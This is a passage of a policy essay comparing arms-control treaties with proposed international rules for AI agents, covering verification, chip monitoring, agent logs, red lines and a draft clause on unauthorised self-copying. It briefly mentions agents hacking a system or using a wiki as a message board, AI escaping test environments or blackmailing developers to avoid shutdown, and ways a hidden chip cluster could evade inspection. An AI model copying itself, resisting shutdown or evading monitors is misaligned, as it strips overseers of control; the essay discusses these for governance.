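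Campaigners had built support for the landmine ban. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and it grew to include more than a thousand groups. Mine survivors and surgeons told governments what the weapons did, and retired officers questioned whether armies needed them. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

Parties have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other explosive remnants of war in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. The treaty didn't cause all of the decline, since wars ended in heavily mined countries such as Angola, and better clearance would have saved lives even without a treaty. Recorded casualties later rose again, to at least 6,279 in 2024, or about 17 a day. The worst-affected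 countries that year were Myanmar and Syria, which had never joined the treaty.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas also stayed out of the treaty, but some of them still changed their conduct. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, the international trade in them almost stopped, and the number of countries producing them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. Singapore's argument is therefore too strong, because a ban can influence governments that reject it. But the influence was weakest when a war made mines useful. Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and in late 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

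### Why members began to leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended withdrawing from the landmine ban, and Finland announced its own plan to withdraw in April. All five countries border Russia. Their governments argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown sharply and that their forces needed every available means of defence. The ban prevented them from using mines against Russia, which had never accepted it and could use mines against them. The five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, after the six months' notice the treaty requires.

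Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a party that is at war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other parties objected.

The five states that withdrew from the landmine ban were among the members with the most to gain from having mines. They made up only about 3% of the membership, but that figure is misleading because most of the roughly 160 remaining states have no hostile army across the border and little use for mines. The governments that left had taken the ban seriously. Finland, for example, joined only in 2012 and destroyed around a million mines.

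A treaty on AI agents without the United States or China could lose members in much the same way. Governments might accept limits while agents were merely convenient, then leave once they believed a rival's unrestricted agents threatened their security or economies. A longer notice period for withdrawal would help a little by giving the other parties time to respond, but few governments will stay bound for years to a rule they think endangers them.

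### Definitions, forums and coalitions for civilian agents

Negotiators on civilian agents would face the same choice between purpose and capability. A definition based on capability suits weapons because few machines can choose a target and kill it. But almost any civilian agent that can browse the web and run code can enter someone else's system, so a ban based on capability would cover most of the industry. A definition based on purpose would cover far too little, because it would miss incidents nobody intended, such as the agents using the German wiki as a message board or the Australian's assistant hacking a gym. If the convention prohibited outcomes instead, negotiators would need a capability test only to determine which developers and operators must take extra precautions.

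Sari's network problem would also recur with AI agents. One company may supply the model, another the software that gives it tools, and a third the account it uses. Several agents may also share a task. Negotiators could argue for years over which of these make up "the agent". They could avoid most of that argument by giving each company duties for the part it controls.

The control measures in the 2025 draft would transfer to AI agents with few changes. They would supplement deployment rules such as permissions and live monitoring with a cap on how many actions an agent takes before a person checks its work and a ban on its changing its own instructions. Requiring a reliable way to stop the system would be less of a burden for a company than for an army, because operators can usually stop a booking agent and restart it the next day, but a drone that shuts down whenever its radio link fails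 may be useless in war. Victims seeking compensation would need the traceability that disappeared from the September report.

The Arms Trade Treaty may be a better precedent for the choice of forum than either the CCW or the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States signed and later announced that it would not ratify. This procedure lets the main developers' home countries help write the rules without letting any of them block a vote. Those countries can still refuse to join, so the procedure works best for rules that are useful without them, such as requirements on anyone who runs agents in a member's territory. It would do little to control tests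 inside a Californian laboratory if the United States stayed out.

A public campaign would help win a convention on AI agents, but it might not win over the major powers. Stop Killer Robots and its allies have persuaded dozens of governments to support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but not the United States or Russia. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Løvold cites, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, but people can support a treaty in a survey without giving anything up. The landmine campaign also had survivors whose injuries anyone could understand, whereas the people harmed by AI agents so far have mostly lost data, time or money. A campaign on their behalf would need a government to set a date and place for signing a treaty, as Canada did for landmines.

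The law of war would be of little use for constraining AI agents. It applies only in armed conflict, where it permits some killing and sets rules for distinguishing military targets from civilians and for judging when the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A company has no comparable right to damage a stranger's computer for a worthwhile goal, so a rule based on the owner's permission would be simpler in this respect than a weapons treaty.

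Weapons treaties also depend on the weapons having one kind of user. Armies own their mines, keep them in depots and train soldiers to obey orders, so a government that joins the Mine Ban Treaty can carry out much of it by instructing its own officials. Companies, hospitals, criminals and people running everyday errands all use civilian AI agents, and no minister has the authority to order all of these users to stop.

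## Verification in arms-control treaties and in a draft AI agreement

A government that accepts limits on AI agents will want to know whether other governments are enforcing the same limits on their own companies. Verification is how the parties to a treaty check on one another, through measures such as declarations, inspections and monitoring. Comparing the conventions on chemical and biological weapons gives some idea of how much verification adds, because they ban similar weapons and have almost the same members, but only the chemical convention has inspectors.

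### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each party must declare any chemical weapons it has and the plants that made them, then destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. The convention also covers ordinary industry, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A government must declare every plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit the larger ones to check the equipment and records against the declaration.

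A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. No party asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the accused might demand an inspection in return.

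The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties at the end of 2023, according to Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*. The only UN members outside it were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Eight parties declared stockpiles, according to India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 72,304 declared tonnes. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, according to the OPCW's annual report (2024).

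The inspectors did less well with weapons that governments hid. Syria joined the convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017 sarin killed dozens more in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. OPCW staff had pointed out gaps in Syria's declaration for years, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council, and the other parties did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Some of the hidden weapons were revealed only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

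Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2017. The next year, Britain accused it of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with an undeclared nerve agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed what the substance was. Russia denied responsibility and remains a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It has 189 parties, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The convention bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and no legal duty to declare laboratories. Parties agreed in the 1980s to exchange information every year, but many do not. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the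 United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to visit the site. Their suspicions were not confirmed until 1992, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

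Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the 2001 compromise text contained most of what the Chemical Weapons Convention has: compulsory declarations of the riskiest facilities, visits to randomly chosen sites to check the declarations, and investigations of suspected violations. About 50 of the roughly 55 participating governments were ready to use it as the basis for a decision. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected it, and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, which caused such an uproar that the parties suspended their review conference on its last day (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*).

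The American statement, published by the State Department's office of International Information Programs, argued that the protocol would not strengthen confidence that states were complying and that visits would endanger military and commercial secrets. The first argument had some merit, because a laboratory can clean a fermentation tank before a visitor arrives. Some specialists thought the talks would have failed anyway, because several other governments were insisting on terms that would have weakened the convention. But the rejection left the parties with no checks. They were still discussing how to strengthen the convention in November 2026, when *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that any new measures must cover the full range of biological threats, including those that AI makes possible.

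Inspections explain only part of the difference between the records of the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Chemical weapons are also easier to verify, because an army needs tonnes of them and has to build factories and depots that outsiders can find. A biological programme can start from a single vial, and the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. Training a leading AI model takes a huge building full of specialised chips, so outsiders can find it, as they can a chemical weapons depot. Verifying a working agent is more like verifying biological weapons, because the finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and the same computer can run it for harmless or harmful purposes.

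### Nuclear safeguards and their limits as a model

Nuclear safeguards are the model people most often propose for AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure, seal and film it to make sure none goes missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in states that accept the protocol.

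*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The analogy holds best for strategy, since both technologies have civilian and military uses and could cause global harm. It is weakest for verification because software is intangible and changes quickly, private companies develop most of it, and governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. For these reasons, many of the works reject a straightforward "IAEA for AI".

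Several proposals would control AI chips much as safeguards control uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones. But Hatz reports that a hidden store of chips is harder to detect than one of nuclear material, because chips give off no radiation. Controls on chips also come too late once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training. Hatz still finds the nuclear analogy useful, partly as a guide to what will not work. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, after both superpowers had become vulnerable to nuclear attack and wanted to stop the weapons spreading further.

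### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply these precedents. It contains a complete draft treaty in fifteen articles. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The four researchers who wrote it work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

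Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans further training (post-training) above 10²³ operations for models that existed before the agreement.

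These limits would have been strict even when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the maximum. Existing models could stay in use, and the draft allows exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), set the same maximum. It proposed a moratorium above 10²⁴ operations and regulation above 10²¹, and would also have banned possessing and using models above the maximum. It required governments to report where their large concentrations of chips were, but left the verification agency to later negotiations, as the Biological Weapons Convention had in effect done.

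Verification is central to the 2025 draft. It measures computing power in units of one H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. Within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, each party would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register it with a new technical body. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Parties would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

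The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is fairly practical because the supply chain is concentrated. Scher and colleagues report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed to produce them.

Inspectors would continuously check that nobody was using the chips in declared facilities for a banned training run. They could install cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were computing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. A cruder method would be to connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator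 would have to switch the chips off. The IAEA already does continuous monitoring on this scale, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

The draft's challenge inspections have a serious weakness. A party would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection first needs consensus in an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting an inspection proceed unless a large majority objects. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services, and by requiring parties to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

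When one party accuses another of a violation, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then demand more monitoring, order the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Parties can take these against any country trying to build superintelligence, even one that never joined. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

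This clause probably would not survive legal review. A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it, and the United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It is hard to argue that a training run is an armed attack. Against a nuclear power, a threat of force would also be either empty or extremely dangerous. For most violations, the realistic penalties are sanctions and the loss of access to chips. Losing access to chips could hurt a country without its own advanced chip factories, because its AI industry would fall behind within a few years.

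### How long a hidden cluster would need

The 16-chip threshold makes sense only in combination with the limit on training. One H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Real training runs never keep chips fully busy, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. For the largest cluster that could stay outside a declared facility, the calculation is:

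- 16 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.5 = 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second
- 10²⁴ operations ÷ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second = 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

The chips run twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use, so the time falls to two years, the figure in the draft. A developer who broke the rules this way would finish with a model well behind its competitors'.

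Larger hidden clusters would be much faster. The table uses the same 8-bit assumptions and adds Scher and colleagues' judgements of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Probably difficult |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
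| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |

Cheating would be most attractive in the middle of this range, where a government could hide 1,000 chips with some hope of success and pass the limit in less than two weeks. At the upper end, a declared centre with 100,000 chips could pass the limit within a few hours. Inspectors would have to monitor it continuously, because a challenge team with a right of entry after 24 hours would arrive too late.

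The limit on post-training is weaker. The same 16 chips could reach 10²³ operations in 73 days outside any declared facility. The run would be illegal, but probably nobody would notice. This gap matters particularly for agents because developers use post-training to teach models to operate tools and finish long tasks.

Better training methods would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could train in 81 days a model that would previously have taken them two years. The draft therefore bans research that would make training more efficient, and proposes interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside some organisations. This ban would be much harder to enforce than the rules on chips, since a few people with a whiteboard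 can do a great deal of research.

### What inspectors could check about working agents

Counting chips reveals very little about agents in use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model from August 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the draft's maximum, but it can run on a single H100. It uses about 5 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and a common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter. An agent that wrote 100 tokens every second for a week would therefore need about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly one sixteen-thousandth of the draft's threshold for monitoring training. Even if the agent read ten times as much text as it wrote, it would use less than a thousandth of that threshold.

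The measurements that distinguish training from use also cannot distinguish harmless agents from harmful ones, because an agent that books appointments and one that breaks into a hospital's computer systems put much the same load on a chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking what existing models are doing is much harder than detecting the training of new ones. They accept this limitation because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. A convention on agents would need to address it, because its purpose would be to prevent harm to outsiders. The draft has almost nothing on the subject beyond a recommendation to "regulate agentic AI interactions".

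Inspectors would have to look at records instead, starting with the agent's log. A useful log would show each action the agent took, when it acted, which account it used and who had given it the task. A company could alter its log after an accident, so every hour it would compute a short digital fingerprint of the log, which takes little computing power, and send it to the regulator. The regulator could not learn the log's contents from the fingerprint, but if anyone later changed a single entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint.

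Fingerprints can't show that a log was complete in the first place. Inspectors would need someone else's records to check that. Most people who run agents rent the model from a provider, which counts tokens for billing, and many also rent computers from a cloud company. If an operator's log shows no activity over a weekend for which the provider billed it for 50 million tokens, the log is incomplete. Inspectors could also compare the log with a victim's network records. Or they could feed the logged inputs back into the same model and see whether it produced roughly the logged actions, a version of the rerunning that the 2025 draft proposes for chips.

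Inspectors could use incident reports to decide where to look. Public counts give only a rough idea of how many incidents occur. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A low count could mean that agents were safe or that nobody was looking for incidents. A government could test its companies' honesty by comparing their reports with those of victims and with a sample of logs. A company that had reported no incidents despite intrusions in its logs would be in clear breach, which is easier to prove than carelessness.

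Evaluators could work on site at the largest developers, with access guaranteed by law instead of depending on the company's goodwill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors present. Resident evaluators at an AI company could check that a test environment was sealed before a risky test began, watch the monitors, and run their own tests of a model's behaviour. They could also cover unreleased models, which have no customers and leave no billing records with an outside provider.

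None of these methods works when someone downloads an open model and runs it at home, because there is no provider and the owner can delete the log. Investigators would have to work backwards from the damage, as police do with ordinary hacking. Biological weapons offer a modest precedent. Since the 1980s the UN Secretary-General has been able to send experts to investigate an alleged attack, even though nobody inspects laboratories beforehand. A similar team for incidents involving AI agents could help countries with few specialists of their own.

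A convention could therefore verify the conduct of a few dozen large companies fairly well, but it could hardly verify anyone else's. Such verification is useful while the most capable agents run on those companies' computers, but it will become less useful as open models improve.

### What verification would cost in secrecy

Verification exposes things the inspected side would prefer to hide. Under the 2025 draft, a developer would have to show inspectors from both the United States and China all the code and data for any sizeable training run. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they read. A developer's methods are among its most valuable secrets, so American companies would probably resist such inspections as strongly as the drug industry resisted visits under the biological protocol.

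The Chemical Weapons Convention's "managed access" rules let a host country protect secrets during a challenge inspection by removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. This works in a chemical plant, where inspectors can still take samples from the pipes. In a data centre, logging off the computers would hide nearly everything the inspectors had come to see. The 2025 draft AI agreement allows less intrusive methods at military and intelligence sites, such as automated monitoring with fewer foreign visitors, although a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project there.

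Inspecting agents' logs raises a privacy problem that inspecting chemical plants does not, because the logs record details of other people's lives. The log of an assistant that handles someone's email and medical appointments may be more revealing than a wiretap. A government could demand such logs in the name of the treaty and use them to find dissidents. Scher and colleagues admit that even their rules on chips and researchers could serve authoritarian ends. Routine inspection of agents' logs would be considerably more dangerous.

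The best compromise is probably to leave the logs with the companies and give the regulator only the fingerprints. Inspectors could open a log after an incident, or as part of a small random sample with the customers' names removed. National inspectors would do most of this work, and foreign ones would see a log only if the agent had caused damage in their country. Other governments would therefore have to trust the national inspectors. Europe might trust Britain's, but the United States and China would not trust each other's. Between those two, verification may have to be limited to information that reveals less, such as the number of chips and the existence of a test facility.

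### When a party leaves

Verification can reveal cheating, but a state can also withdraw openly. Most arms-control treaties allow this if "extraordinary events" have endangered the state's supreme interests, and the state itself decides whether they have. Finke examined eight agreements on weapons and the environment, including the nuclear, biological and ozone treaties, and found none that sets out conditions under which its purpose would be complete and the whole treaty would end. Their exit provisions deal mainly with withdrawal by a single state.

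North Korea's case shows that such a clause can do little to keep a determined government in a treaty. In 1993, after the IAEA demanded to inspect suspected nuclear sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reversed itself before the withdrawal took effect. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea kept its weapons.

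Democracies also withdraw from arms-control treaties. In 2002, after giving the required notice, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet missile defences for thirty years, because it wanted protection against terrorists and smaller hostile states. The day after the withdrawal, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by a separate treaty on nuclear warheads. Even a lawful exit can therefore damage other agreements.

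Finke recommends that a limit on AI training last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely speed up again. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a state could leave earlier by giving four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the parties would have just enough time to leave and stay ahead.

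The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make leaving far harder. It has no end date and requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The state could still be a target of protective actions after it left.

Finke's short notice period reassures a government that is deciding whether to join, while the year's notice in the 2025 draft protects those that stay. The earlier calculation supports the longer period, because a state that kept 100,000 chips could exceed the training limit within three hours of its notice expiring, and the other parties would have only the notice period in which to respond. But the duty to hand over the chips is unrealistic. A government that leaves because it feels threatened will not give them up first, and the United States would be very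 unlikely to join on those terms. Scher and colleagues mention a technical alternative that would let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters remotely. That would need secure hardware that does not yet exist, and each side would have to trust the other never to use the shutdown in an unrelated crisis.

A convention on how agents behave could let states leave more easily. If a state stopped requiring logs and monitors, its companies could move somewhat faster, but it would not suddenly possess a model that nobody else had. The greater harm would be that investigators abroad might lose access to records of past incidents. International law already provides that leaving a treaty does not cancel obligations that arose while the state was a party. The convention should explicitly apply that rule to logs by requiring a departing state to make its companies preserve them and to answer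 requests about any incident that happened before it left.

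## Proposed bans on specific agent behaviour

Inspectors can check an agent's log for violations only if governments have agreed what the agent must not do. The shortest proposals are lists of red lines, which are specific AI behaviours or uses that supporters want prohibited. These lists are the closest thing in AI policy to the ban on torture, because they would prohibit a few acts without exception.

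### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing that March, proposes five red lines. AI systems should not:

- be able to copy or improve themselves unless a person explicitly approves and assists
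- act to increase their own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to IDAIS, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance also signed. Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists showed them the list, but this did not commit their government to anything.

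The wording would cause problems in a treaty because the line on power prohibits conduct, while the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit having an ability, even if the system never uses it.

Later meetings dealt more with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice in September 2024, would make developers demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for an international body to support "Global Verifiable Red Lines". Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, concentrated on attackers who use AI. For models with dangerous hacking abilities, the scientists no longer asked for a ban. The declaration's full text, also published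 by Tsinghua, proposes thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". This is more realistic than the Beijing wording, because by then leading models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, two nonprofits launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The Verge reported that more than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch. The totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's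 head of information security signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

The campaign does not endorse any particular red line. Its examples include bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on systems that pass themselves off as human, on self-replication without human authorisation, and on systems that nobody can immediately shut down. Its organisers report that the same six areas of danger came up at every workshop. But experts can agree that cyberattacks, for example, are dangerous without agreeing on which tools to forbid. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which lists seven areas of danger, states that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants".

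National laws offer few precedents for banning specific agent behaviour. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that existing bans mostly concern how people use AI, whereas the international debate is largely about what models can do. Across the twenty jurisdictions, it finds only one prohibition related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities.

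Governments have begun to respond, though not with prohibitions. On 21 September 2026, leaders including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calling for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories included 21 countries and the European Commission, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. President Trump told the General Assembly the same week that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call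 for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already gone further than the leaders on 7 September, when he asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines. He told the Human Rights Council that an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

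The leaders' call was neither of the things the campaign had suggested to meet its deadline, a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Three days after the call appeared, the campaign's organisers and their allies used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments again to open negotiations. Their first demand was now a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. That would restrict development, so it resembles limits on training more than a ban on conduct. In late November the UN secretary-general asked for safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline, and even if they do as he asks, the agreement would come almost a year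 late.

### Turning a red line into a treaty clause

Unauthorised copying is a good red line to test because it is more concrete than power-seeking and could make an agent very hard to switch off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines autonomous replication as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself, spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles without human help.

A treaty binds states, so the clause has to begin with their obligations. The first article of the draft by Scher and colleagues obliges each party not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone within its jurisdiction from building it. A clause on copying could open similarly: "No Party shall allow its own agents to copy themselves without authorisation, and each Party shall take all reasonable measures to prevent such copying by anyone within its jurisdiction." The words "all reasonable measures"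 set a standard of due diligence. The national laws that carry out the clause should cover companies that rent out computers as well as developers and operators, because an agent run from one country may put a copy on a server in another. Only the second country can order the server's owner to shut the copy down.

A ban on agents copying themselves must define copying. Many agents run on a model hosted by a provider and have no access to the file that contains it, so they cannot copy the model. But such an agent could open a second account with the provider and enter its own instructions, notes and passwords, which would produce a working duplicate. The Beijing statement covers this case by including the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The clause could therefore read: "An agent copies itself when it causes another agent of similar or greater ability to run, whether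 or not both use the same model."

Self-improvement should have a separate clause because it is much harder to define. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that even optimising a compiler, the program that translates code for a machine, could count as self-improvement.

The Beijing scientists required human approval and assistance for every copy. Requiring assistance adds little except work, and approving copies one by one would soon become meaningless, since a person who receives 200 requests an hour will stop reading them. It would be better to let people approve copies in advance, within limits: "Authorisation is a recorded decision by an identified person responsible for the agent, made beforehand, that sets how many copies may run, on which computers and accounts, and until when." Approval by another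 AI system would not count, nor would a default setting the operator never saw or approval the agent obtained by deceiving someone. The owner of each computer would also have to agree.

The required state of mind should depend on the penalty. Someone who deliberately releases a self-copying agent, or knows that it will probably spread and runs it anyway, should face criminal charges. A company that neglects a required precaution should pay a fine, even if no copying follows. Operators should compensate the owners of invaded servers regardless of fault, as with oil spills from tankers, because the operator, not the server's owner, chose to run the agent.

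To prove a breach, investigators would compare the authorisation with the computing provider's records. If the authorisation allows 20 copies and the cloud company's bill shows 35, they would not need to establish what the agent was trying to do. A single copy on a machine whose owner never agreed to it would also prove a breach. The IDAIS scientists want developers to carry the burden of proof in general, which is a lot to ask, but the clause could shift the burden only after investigators found a copy outside the authorised limits. The operator would then have to show that the required precautions had been working. Investigators would still have to find out whose agent it was, which may be impossible if someone ran an open model at home.

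After a breach, the operator would have to stop every copy, cancel the passwords and accounts the copies had used, preserve the logs and tell the regulator. New York's RAISE Act gives companies about 72 hours to report an incident, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. That is reasonable for a full report, but a first warning about software that is still spreading should reach the regulator and any other country involved within a few hours. If a government repeatedly failed to enforce the rule, the other parties could restrict its companies' access to their markets, a penalty the Beijing scientists also favoured.

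### Cloud software and helper agents

Online shops already use scaling programs, which launch more copies of a shop's software when it gets busy and remove them when customers leave. The clause does not cover this because neither program is an AI agent. AI services use the same technique. If demand for an assistant doubles, scaling software may start another 50 copies of it. Although these copies are agents, the clause still does not apply because the assistant did not cause the copying.

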